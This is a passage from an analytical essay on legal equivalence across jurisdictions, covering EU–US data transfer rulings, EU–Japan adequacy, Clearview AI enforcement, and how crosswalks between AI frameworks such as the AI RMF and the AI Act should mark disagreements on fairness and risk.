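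The principles had an exception for national security, public interest and law enforcement. If an American law required a company to hand over data, the company had to obey it and disregard the principles. The government agencies that received the data had never promised to follow the principles.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked Ireland's data protection regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused, partly because the European Commission had already found that the United States protected personal data adequately. An Irish court then referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

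In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that for a foreign country's data protection to be "adequate", it must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country's rules and methods may differ from the EU's as long as they are effective in practice. This is close to Zweigert and Kötz's test of functional equivalence, except that a wrong answer here can make a company's data transfers illegal.

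The judges said that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life, and that a law giving people no legal way to see, correct or delete their data violates the essence of the right to a remedy. No gain in security could justify either law.

But the judges struck down Safe Harbour on a narrower formal ground. The Commission had compared a list of company promises with EU law but had never found that American law ensured adequate protection, so the judges did not need to examine the promises. An equally careful crosswalk of two AI frameworks would have the same defect if its author never checked which other laws override those frameworks.

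The Commission knew about the problem before the court ruled. In 2013 it found that American authorities could use Europeans' data beyond what national security strictly required, and that Europeans had no means of redress. It concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue in its existing form, but that revoking it would harm the companies that relied on it. The scheme lasted another two years. Officials have a reason to keep a declaration of equivalence they doubt when thousands of companies depend on it.

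### Privacy Shield and the disagreement over surveillance

The Commission corrected the formal fault in its 2016 decision on Privacy Shield. It examined American surveillance law at length and found that any intrusion would be limited to what was strictly necessary, with effective legal protection against abuse. The court now had to decide whether that finding was correct.

In July 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Case C-311/18* (2020), usually called Schrems II, that American protection of personal data was not essentially equivalent to the EU's. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the surveillance programmes once a year but does not check whether the agencies have chosen the right individuals. The statute sets no limits on surveillance for foreign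 intelligence and gives foreigners no guarantees. Under a separate presidential order, agencies could also collect data in bulk on its way to the United States, without judicial review.

A presidential directive required American intelligence agencies to take Europeans' privacy into account, but the US government told the court that Europeans could not enforce the directive before American judges. Europeans who suspected that an agency had read their messages could complain to the Privacy Shield ombudsperson, a senior State Department official. The court found that this official was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

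The fault that the EU's judges found with American surveillance seems to reflect a difference in values. American law protects Americans' communications more than those of foreigners abroad, while the judges gave the nurse's privacy enough weight to require limits on surveillance of her too. But they also said that the rights to privacy and data protection "are not absolute rights", and they applied a proportionality test.

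The court's objection over remedies is a more mixed case. An American official could argue that inspectors, congressional committees and the special court control the agencies, so being unable to sue is a difference of technique. But the EU's Charter gives people a right to a hearing before an independent tribunal, so the judges in Luxembourg considered being able to sue part of what the nurse was owed.

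European governments have not always followed this standard themselves. Until 2020, German law placed few limits on how the country's foreign intelligence service monitored foreigners abroad. In May of that year, two months before Schrems II, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the service had to respect their privacy.

The limits inside the EU are still in dispute. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who gives non-binding advice to the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered a Belgian law that makes telecoms companies store data about customers' calls and locations. According to the court's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar thinks even general and indiscriminate storage could be lawful under strict conditions. Companies would have to keep the categories of data completely separate, so that nobody could combine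 them into a picture of someone's life. Belgium's law lacked this safeguard, and Szpunar advised the court to reject several of its rules, so Belgium may also fall short of the standard that Privacy Shield failed to meet.

Unlike a crosswalk with an empty column for differences, the Commission's decision included some of the evidence against its own conclusion. The Commission acknowledged that at least some of the legal bases for surveillance gave Europeans no remedy. The judges cited this passage when they struck the decision down. The decision did not entirely hide the disagreement, but a company that read only the conclusion would have missed it.

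After the ruling, many companies switched to standard contracts, in which the American recipient promises to protect the data. The court had allowed these contracts but told regulators to stop transfers if the recipient could not keep the promise. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers that relied on such contracts.

### The Data Privacy Framework on appeal

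For the third scheme, the United States changed its own rules. In October 2022 President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court within the Justice Department. The nurse in Vienna could now complain to a US intelligence official through her country's regulator, then ask the new court to review the result. She would not learn whether anyone had monitored her, only that the review had either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy.

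The order takes the words "necessary" and "proportionate" from EU law, which makes it a legal transplant. American officials interpret them under American law, so Legrand would doubt that they mean the same as they do at the EU's Court of Justice. The European Commission accepted them in July 2023.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He also sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025.

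Latombe appealed on 31 October. The official notice, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds, which also show what the General Court decided:

- **Independence:** The General Court found that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges did not undermine their independence. Latombe says it misjudged the evidence.
- **Legal basis:** It held that a tribunal's safeguards matter more than the type of text that creates it. Latombe objects that the review court is not a tribunal established by law.
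- **Bulk collection:** It held that agencies do not need permission from an independent authority before they collect data in bulk, because judges can review the collection afterwards. Latombe says this misreads Schrems II and conflicts with a 2021 ruling of the European Court of Human Rights on British surveillance.
- **Secret changes:** It accepted the president's power to update the list of purposes for bulk collection. Latombe objects that the president can do this in secret.

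The ground on legal basis is mostly technical. If the judges are equally independent in practice, the nurse gains little from a statute, except that a later president could not repeal it alone. The ground on bulk collection concerns when the check takes place, which is more than a technical question. A review afterwards comes too late if collecting the nurse's messages already wrongs her, but it may be enough if only misuse does. In Schrems II the EU judges said that storing personal data interferes with people's rights even if it causes them no inconvenience. That helps Latombe, although the judges also accept that some interference is justified.

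Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, describes the framework as politically fragile and legally untested at the Court of Justice. A later US ruling supported the claim of political fragility. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president could dismiss a member of the FTC without cause. Until then, Congress had been able to protect the members of such agencies from dismissal at will (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). The EU's treaties require an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the Commission had relied on the FTC for much of that supervision in the United States.

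The privacy group noyb, whose honorary chair is Schrems, counted 259 places in the Commission's decision that rely on the FTC. In noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision. Officials on both sides disagree with him. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that an American official expects no practical effect because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. A Commission official said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review the framework, and the Commission was still assessing it in November.

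On 19 November 2026, Latombe's appeal was still pending and more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework. Schrems's lawyers were still drafting a new complaint, which could matter more than the appeal. The General Court assessed American protection as it stood in July 2023, but in 2015 the Court of Justice said that judges examining an adequacy decision must also consider later events.

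The dispute over the FTC is about who should control a regulator. The EU's treaties protect supervision from political interference, while the Supreme Court's majority gave more weight to the president's control of the executive. So far the effect on people may be small, because the FTC could still act if an American hotel chain misused a German guest's data. But it would become serious for the guest if a president told the FTC to leave that chain alone.

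### Equivalence with Japan

The Commission's adequacy decision on Japan has been less contested. In January 2019 the Commission and Japan recognised each other's data protection on the same day. Their officials had found several gaps between Japanese and EU law, and Japan's regulator had closed them with Supplementary Rules that bind Japanese companies when they handle data from the EU.

| Subject | Japanese law in 2019 | Extra rule for data from the EU |
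|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | The special category did not include sexual orientation or trade union membership | Companies must treat both as sensitive |
| Data that a company will delete within six months | People had no right to see or correct it | People have the same rights as for other data |
| Anonymised data | A company could keep information about how it removed people's identities, if it stored it securely | The company must destroy that information, so that nobody can reverse the process |
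| Transfers to another country | A company could rely on a certification scheme run by Asia-Pacific governments | That certification is not enough |

The rule on sensitive data probably reflects a difference in values. If a carmaker in Nagoya held personnel files from its German factory, it had to treat a German worker's union membership as sensitive, but not a Japanese worker's. Japan accepted the EU's view for people whose data came from the EU, without having to change its view of what its own workers were owed. Companies could read exactly where the two views differed.

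Writing down a difference between countries' rules lets legislators decide whether they still want it. The rule on short-lived data reflected one such difference, which ended in 2022 when Japan abolished the six-month exception for everybody.

In its first review, in 2023, the Commission concluded that the arrangement worked well. But it was reviewing its own decision, and the Supplementary Rules do not bind Japan's police or intelligence services. For those agencies, the Commission relied on written assurances from the Japanese government, much as it had relied on American officials' letters for Privacy Shield. The Court of Justice has never examined whether the assurances are good enough. The record shows that extra rules can deal with differences between company duties, but not that Japan's surveillance law would survive a case like Schrems II.

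A recognition agreement on medicines has worked for a simpler reason. Since 2019, the United States and all EU countries have been able to rely on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people. Both sides want a tablet to contain what the label promises, so officials only had to establish that the other side's inspectors were competent. The agreement is good evidence that equivalence can hold for rules near the mechanical end of Kahn-Freund's scale, but it gives little reason to trust a crosswalk's row on fairness.

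### Clearview AI under different laws

Two countries can reach different results even when their values don't differ. Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Its software turns each face into a numerical profile, so a police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person. Regulators in several countries judged nearly the same conduct, although no authority had declared their laws on it to be equivalent.

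| Place | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2021 | The regulator ordered Clearview to delete one complainant's facial profile |
| Italy, Greece and France, 2022 | Each regulator fined Clearview €20 million |
| Austria, 2023 | The regulator found the processing unlawful but imposed no fine |
| Netherlands, 2024 | The regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom, 2022–2025 | The regulator imposed a £7.5 million fine; one tribunal cancelled it, and a higher one reopened the case |
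| Illinois, 2022 | In a settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States, or to police in Illinois for five years |
| US federal court, 2025 | A judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the photographs a claim to 23% of the company's value |

The five EU results before the Dutch fine range from the deletion of one profile to a €20 million fine, although all the regulators applied the same regulation and objected to the same practice. The regulators differed far more in their procedures than in their views of privacy. The Hamburg regulator was dealing with one man's complaint, while the Italian regulator had investigated the whole business.

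The British case was about jurisdiction. Britain had kept the text of the EU's data protection law almost unchanged when it left the EU. The first tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were by then all foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 the higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. The first tribunal had not decided that Clearview's business was acceptable, though anyone who compared only the results in 2024 might have concluded that Britain cared less about facial privacy than France.

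The comparison with the United States does involve values, but American states also differ from one another. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get people's written consent before collecting their facial profiles. Clearview argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech allowed it to collect and analyse public photographs, but in 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Illinois's position on what a company owes the person in a photograph is closer to Italy's than to that of the many American states with no such law.

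After the settlements, Clearview could still sell to police outside Illinois, and its customers include American federal agencies. In the EU, the AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases since February 2025, even if police would use the software to find a murderer. This gap exists partly because the two sides give privacy different weight against the benefits of solving crimes. But settlements are compromises, and the 23% share partly reflected how little cash Clearview had, so neither settlement shows exactly what American law required.

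Clearview has denied that EU law applies to it, because it has no offices or customers in the EU. In 2023 the French regulator demanded a further €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it was obeying the first order. Even if a crosswalk matched the French and Illinois rules on consent quite accurately, someone in Lyon might find it much harder than someone in Chicago to get any remedy from the company.

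### Why failures are easier to see than successes

The Court of Justice struck down both of the EU–US data schemes it examined, but these cases may not show how reliable recognised equivalence is in general. People tend to challenge decisions that seem weak and affect many people, and the EU–US schemes covered the data of hundreds of millions of Facebook users.

The failure rate among equivalence declarations challenged in court can be much higher than the error rate among all declarations. Suppose officials declare 100 pairs of rules equivalent and are wrong about ten. Challengers take five of the wrong declarations and two of the 90 correct ones to court, and the judges decide every case correctly. Five of the seven challenged declarations fail, a rate of 71%, although only 10% of all the declarations were wrong.

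The history of adequacy decisions fits this pattern. The court has annulled one other, a 2004 decision on airline passengers' data that also concerned the United States. It did so on purely technical grounds, because the Commission had used its data protection powers for a matter of public security. In January 2024 the Commission reviewed eleven older decisions, on places from Argentina to Switzerland, and kept them all.

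Yet a declaration can also survive because the people it harms do not know they are being harmed. Safe Harbour lasted fifteen years, and Schrems brought his complaint only after Snowden had leaked secret documents. If some of the eleven older decisions are wrong in a similar way, the lack of lawsuits would not reveal it. In the calculation, nobody challenged five of the ten wrong declarations, and an outside observer could not distinguish those five from the 88 correct ones that also stayed out of court.

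AI crosswalks are likely to produce even fewer cases, because their rows have no legal effect that a court could annul. A rejected applicant could sue an employer that relied on a row, but would first have to find out that software had made the decision. The judge would then rule on whether the employer had broken the law, and might never see the crosswalk that led the employer's compliance officer to stop work too early.

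## Should a crosswalk leave disagreements unstated or mark them?

A rejected applicant may never find out that a crosswalk misled the employer's compliance officer, so the best time to prevent the mistake is when writing the crosswalk. Marking every row where two countries disagree could help, but people often cooperate well because they leave their disagreements alone, so the marks could also make cooperation harder.

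### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that judges who disagree about basic values can still decide cases by making "incompletely theorised agreements". They agree on who wins and on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper questions. Legislators can do the same. Two legislators can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, even though one may believe humans owe something to nature and the other that an obscure plant might contain a useful medicine.

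Sunstein's main example is the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines on punishment. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence of how small changes in a sentence affect crime. The members gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. Sunstein admits those sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice.

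Agreements like this let busy officials make decisions without first settling a philosophical argument. They also make losing easier to accept, because a judge who rules on narrow grounds does not reject everything the losing side believes, and that side may win the next case.

Many crosswalk rows can reasonably leave disagreements unstated. A European regulator may want a lender to keep event logs so that rejected borrowers can prove discrimination, while an American bank may want them so that its engineers can find faults. If the same logs serve both purposes, matching the two requirements without giving the reasons does no harm. Adding the reasons might start an unnecessary argument.

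The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice for their own reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because belief is none of the state's business. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses similar approaches to AI, in which people keep their different values and agree only on principles for AI.

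Sunstein notes that Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstract principles but disagree about particular cases, while Sunstein was more interested in people who agree about cases but disagree on principles. The distinction matters for crosswalks because a row that puts "fair" beside "non-discrimination" contains only abstractions. The row may show that two governments share an aim, but it doesn't show that they would make the same decision about a particular job applicant.

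Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, calls agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions. But in the 1994 lectures he warns that people who never agreed to such a phrase must then decide much of what it means. He mentions legislators who require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to define those terms. Article 9 of the AI Act does this when it requires developers to reduce risk as far as "technically feasible".

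Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to two groups of researchers in AI policy, one concerned with present problems such as biased software and the other with the long-term dangers of more capable systems. Both groups might support limits on publishing research that criminals could misuse, but for different reasons. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

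Stix and Maas cite historical evidence, including the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. They credit these scientists, who agreed on concrete policy goals, with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, according to Stix and Maas, missed a chance to influence policy. Two selected cases can't show that unity increases researchers' influence, but they make it plausible.

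The argument only partly carries over to governments. Researchers who jointly ask for a law will discover how far they agree when somebody drafts it, but two governments can publish a crosswalk without ever drafting anything together, so they may never find out.

Stix and Maas also write that such agreements may break down without warning, because nobody has recorded where the agreement ends. An agreement may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They reserve the phrase "worst-of-both-worlds" for agreeing on a vague principle, which discourages people from discussing it and still produces no policy. A fairness row that contains only headings comes close to this.

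### Shared words in 84 guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other organisations in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and dignity in only 13.

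These numbers depend on how the researchers grouped words. They counted equality, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility and redress, among other ideas, as "justice and fairness". The category works much like a row in a crosswalk, because a guideline that asked a bank to offer a complaints procedure and one that asked it to lend equally to every ethnic group could both count towards the 68.

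But Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered and how to put it into practice. On transparency, for example, most proposals for audits came from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while companies were more likely to propose technical solutions. An audit lets an outsider check the company, but a company that builds its own explanation tool decides what the outsider sees.

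The sample was also less global than "convergence" suggests. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own.

The review is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the AI RMF and the AI Act, but later research found similar problems. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of academic literature, reported that most organisations were reluctant to adopt such principles because they were so vague, and that the groups writing them disagreed about how to apply them. Fritz and Giardini compared actual rules and found only three requirements common to all seven jurisdictions. Their comparison measures something different, but it also fits the idea that agreement shrinks as texts become more specific.

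### Who pays when the agreement breaks down?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that words like "fairness" and "dignity" conceal political and ethical conflict. Reasonable people interpret these words differently because they start from different beliefs. The conflict appears only when somebody tries to build or use a system, so until then people can easily mistake a compromise on wording for consensus.

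Medicine also relies on vague principles, such as doing good to the patient, and copes with them fairly well. Mittelstadt thinks this is because doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and can draw on a long history of professional practice. Ethics committees help with difficult cases, and a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise. AI developers have no comparable profession, and a company's main duties are to its shareholders. Developers are therefore left to decide for themselves what a vague principle means. The people affected have to rely on the developer's conscience, the company's fear for its reputation, or public anger.

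Someone who loses in Sunstein's courtroom has at least taken part in the case and heard the judge's reasons, but an applicant rejected by hiring software had no part in any agreement about "fairness". When two governments match their words to avoid an argument, this applicant may miss out on a job as a result.

Mittelstadt wrote before the EU had a law on AI. Once authorities can enforce the AI Act's high-risk duties, developers in Europe will have less freedom to interpret vague words in their own favour. His criticism still applies to voluntary frameworks. Mittelstadt also concedes that ambiguity can be useful, because it lets people adapt a principle to its context. A bank and a cancer clinic, for example, probably need different measures of fairness.

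### When silence is safe

Sunstein and Mittelstadt mostly address different kinds of omission. Sunstein defends people who agree on what to do and say little about why. Mittelstadt objects when people use the same word without settling what it requires anyone to do. A crosswalk can be consistent with both arguments if it marks where two rules lead to different conduct, without explaining the moral theory behind either rule.

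On this view, the row on event logs needs no comment if the same logs satisfy both rules, but the fairness row needs one because an employer could satisfy one entry and break the law behind the other. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. A crosswalk can do this by including a case in which the two entries give different results.

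Leaving a difference in conduct unstated can be reasonable if somebody with authority will settle it before people get hurt, but no court does this for crosswalks. A crosswalk that doesn't mark disagreements may help officials begin a negotiation, and it does little harm while it stays in their briefing papers. The risk grows if they publish it and companies use it to decide how much compliance work to do.

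The reasons for a difference are more useful to negotiators than to compliance officers, because new wording may resolve a technical difference but will only hide a disagreement about values. A table for negotiators should therefore mark whether the difference in each row is about technique or values, even if the published version gives only the case.

### NIST's labels for relationships

NIST already has a method for recording how two texts relate. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, but expect it to work for other subjects. They complain that many mappings say only that two items are related, so readers must guess whether the items are equivalent or overlapping, or whether one is a step towards the other.

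The method offers several styles of mapping. These three are the most relevant:

| Style | What the author can record | Label for a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain crosswalk | That two items are related | None |
| Supportive mapping | Supports, is supported by, identical, equivalent, contrary, no relationship | "Contrary" |
| Set theory mapping | Subset, intersects, equal, superset, no relationship | None |

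In a supportive mapping, the author can also say how one item helps with another. The first may be an example of how to achieve the second, an integral part of it, or something that has to come before it. For instance, a company has to list its AI systems before it can assess their risks. A customer survey is only an example of how to look for unfair treatment, since the company could look in other ways.

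In a set theory mapping, the author also states whether the comparison is about wording, meaning or results. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain nearly identical sentences about managing credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The wording of the two sentences only overlaps, but their meaning is equal if both documents use these words for the same people. Comparing results is close to what Zweigert and Kötz recommended. It would be the most useful comparison for fairness. It would also be the hardest, because the author would have to know what happens to applicants under each rule.

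Set theory mapping has no "contrary" label, which can hide a conflict between rules. Suppose one country tells employers to store rejected applicants' data securely for two years, so that auditors can check for bias. Another tells them to store it securely but delete it after six months. Someone mapping these rules would choose "intersects", because both require secure storage. But that label would also fit two rules that both require secure storage and otherwise deal with unrelated topics. A reader couldn't tell from it that an employer cannot obey both countries' rules for the same data, whereas "contrary" would make this clear.

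But the label "contrary" does not show whether two countries disagree about values. They might care equally about privacy and bias and differ only in how long they think an audit takes. By contrast, the AI RMF and the AI Act reflect different values about emotion recognition at work, but a company can comply with both by not buying the software, so a crosswalk's author might reasonably decide that the texts don't contradict each other. The label alone is therefore not enough, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend that authors also record the rationale for each relationship.

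Labels can also disappear. Scarfone and colleagues point out that anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting the labels. If a consultant copied only the two columns of matched items into a spreadsheet, a pair marked "contrary" would look like any other match.

### Why links do not chain

Even with better labels, a company can't match framework A to C by following links through B. Suppose A contains tasks 1 to 6, B contains tasks 5 to 10, and C contains tasks 9 to 14. B shares two tasks with each of the others, but A and C share none.

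Two items in a crosswalk can also both fall under a third, broader item and have little to do with each other. New York's audit of selection rates and the AI Act's check of training data are both ways of managing harmful bias, but an employer could complete the audit without looking at the training data.

Chaining "equal" links is less safe than it looks, because authors use the label for items that are not quite identical. If each link allows one difference in every ten tasks, the two ends of a five-link chain may share only half their tasks. "Subset" links can be chained if every author compared the same thing, but not if one compared wording and the next compared results. Scarfone and colleagues warn that A may support B in a different way than B supports C, because each author has a particular purpose and assumptions.

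NIST nevertheless offers a tool that finds indirect links between cybersecurity and privacy documents. In *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) explain that the results are neither verified nor authoritative, and that even when a link is labelled "equal", carrying out one item does not imply compliance with the other. They recommend the tool as a way to save time. In their example, a requirement on configuration management is linked through a shared document to four items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so an analyst can begin with those four instead of reading everything. Chained AI crosswalks could likewise help analysts decide what to read first.

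### A fairness row and a risk row, rewritten

Scarfone and colleagues ask authors to state who a mapping is for, why someone would use it, which direction it runs and how thorough it is. The table below applies this to two subjects where plain rows mislead. The fairness row refers to EU discrimination law as well as the AI Act, which relies on that law.

| | Fairness | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
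| From | AI RMF 1.0, "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed" | AI RMF 1.0, on setting and documenting a risk tolerance |
| To | EU law on indirect discrimination at work, with Article 10 of the AI Act | Article 9 of the AI Act, on residual risk |
| Purpose | To show an employer that follows the AI RMF what else to check before using hiring software in Germany | To show a developer whether its existing risk records are enough for Article 9 |
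| Relation | Supports, as an example: bias tests are one way to find a disadvantage that the employer may have to justify | Supports, as an example: the records help to explain how the developer judged the risk |
| Case that separates the entries | Software favours applicants who live nearby, because they resign less often. Few people from one ethnic group live nearby. The employer measures the gap, records it and keeps the criterion. A German court could find the criterion unnecessary. | Exam-marking software wrongly fails 1 in 2,000 pupils. The developer has reasonably set its limit at 1 in 1,000. A second check would cut the rate to 1 in 10,000 but double the running costs. |
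| What differs | How much the employer's convenience counts against equal chances, and who decides | How much cost counts against pupils' interests, if Article 9 excludes cost; no court has ruled on this |
| Thoroughness | One known difference; there may be others | One known difference; there may be others |

If 200,000 pupils take the exam, the current software wrongly fails 100 of them, and the second check would reduce this to 20. Under the AI RMF, the developer may leave out the second check, but a strict reading of Article 9 would require it once the high-risk rules apply to exam software in December 2027.

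Neither row uses the label "contrary". The employer can satisfy both entries by dropping the criterion, and the developer can satisfy both by adding the check. Whenever one rule allows something that a stricter rule forbids, following the stricter rule usually satisfies both. A crosswalk could therefore contain serious disagreements about values without any row qualifying as "contrary".

"Contrary" fits better when each rule requires what the other forbids. A developer could hardly sell the same chatbot, with the same instructions, under both China's duty to uphold Socialist Core Values and the US order on ideologically neutral models.

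The case a row needs also depends on the row's direction. Instead of the case about applicants who live nearby, a row from EU law to the AI RMF would need one about, for example, a small German employer that hires fairly without testing or documenting anything. The employer would comply with discrimination law but would not follow the AI RMF's recommendation to evaluate fairness and record the results.

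The rewritten rows can also mislead, because a vivid example may make readers think that everything else matches. The line on thoroughness is therefore necessary. The cases also need revision when the law changes or a court decides the open question about cost.

### Keeping each framework's verdict on risk

Dhiman proposed a similar approach to risk assessments in August 2026. A company would keep one register of its safeguards and link each of them to the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act. It could use the same test report for all three, but it would have to record its conclusion about risk under each framework separately.

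One of Dhiman's examples is hospital software that decides which scans a radiologist should look at first. Under the AI Act, the software is high-risk. The hospital's own assessment, following the AI RMF, might find that little risk remains. Averaging "high" and "low" into "medium" could lead the hospital to neglect duties that the law imposes regardless of its own assessment. Recording both ratings in the register prevents the internal rating from replacing the legal one unnoticed.

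This is a sensible safeguard, but the two verdicts do not necessarily reflect different values. Both can be correct, because "high-risk" is a legal category that determines which duties apply, while the hospital's verdict is about how much harm to expect. The disagreement about values comes later, when somebody decides how much of the remaining harm patients should have to accept.

Dhiman is less careful about fairness. The proposal traces a single principle, "protection against discriminatory outcomes", through a company's fairness policy, a method for measuring bias and Article 10 of the AI Act to a bias evaluation. That works only if "discriminatory" means roughly the same thing in all the frameworks. Dhiman's rule could easily be extended to record separately whether a system meets the company's measure of bias and whether a court would probably accept the result.

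Dhiman suggests, but has not yet run, a field trial to measure how much duplicated work the proposal saves and how many gaps it finds, compared with running three separate programmes. Another useful test would be to give some compliance officers a plain row and others an annotated one, then ask both groups whether a particular hiring system would be lawful in Germany. This would show whether marking differences prevents the mistakes that plain rows may cause.

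### Cost, diplomacy and AI

Annotated rows take longer to write. If two specialists each spent two hours on every one of the 39 topics in the second US–Japan crosswalk, they would need 156 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. A plain table takes the publisher less time but leaves the work to its readers, who, as Scarfone and colleagues note, still have to read and understand both documents. If 100 companies each spent ten hours on this, they would spend 1,000 hours in total. The publisher has little reason to count those hours, because its own staff don't work them.

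Authors can also reduce the effort of marking disagreements. Scarfone and colleagues suggest working in phases and warn against mapping every small detail just because it is possible. A publisher could start by marking disagreements about fairness, acceptable risk and banned uses, where a mistaken match can hurt people who never see the table, and leave the row on event logs unmarked.

Diplomatic reluctance may be harder to overcome. A joint crosswalk needs the consent of both governments, and an official who agreed to write "contrary" beside "fairness" might have to explain it to a minister or a journalist. An official who writes "no differences noted" avoids that risk. The EU and Japan did publish the gaps between their data protection laws, but they had a strong incentive, because closing those gaps allowed personal data to flow freely, and an AI crosswalk offers nothing comparable.

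Officials would probably find it easier to agree on a separating case than on a label. They can accept that a German court might reject a criterion without agreeing that either country has the wrong idea of fairness. If even this is too awkward, a university or another independent body could publish the cases beside the official table. That body would have less authority, but also less reason to avoid embarrassing anyone.

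AI models can draft a table of this size in minutes. Scarfone and colleagues wrote in 2024 that mapping ordinary prose requires human interpretation, but models can now do much of the reading, so checking the result is more likely to be the slowest step. If publishers skip the checks, they will probably produce many more tables in which every row looks plausible. A model trained on existing crosswalks might also repeat their omissions, and a model asked to find the matching clause may supply one even where no good match exists.

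It would be better to ask the model for a realistic system that satisfies one entry and breaches the other. One sound case is enough to disprove equivalence, and a lawyer can check a specific case about a hiring criterion more easily than a general claim that two fairness rules correspond. If the model finds no such case, the publisher should record that a search found none. This is a weaker claim than "equivalent", because no number of matching cases can prove equivalence.
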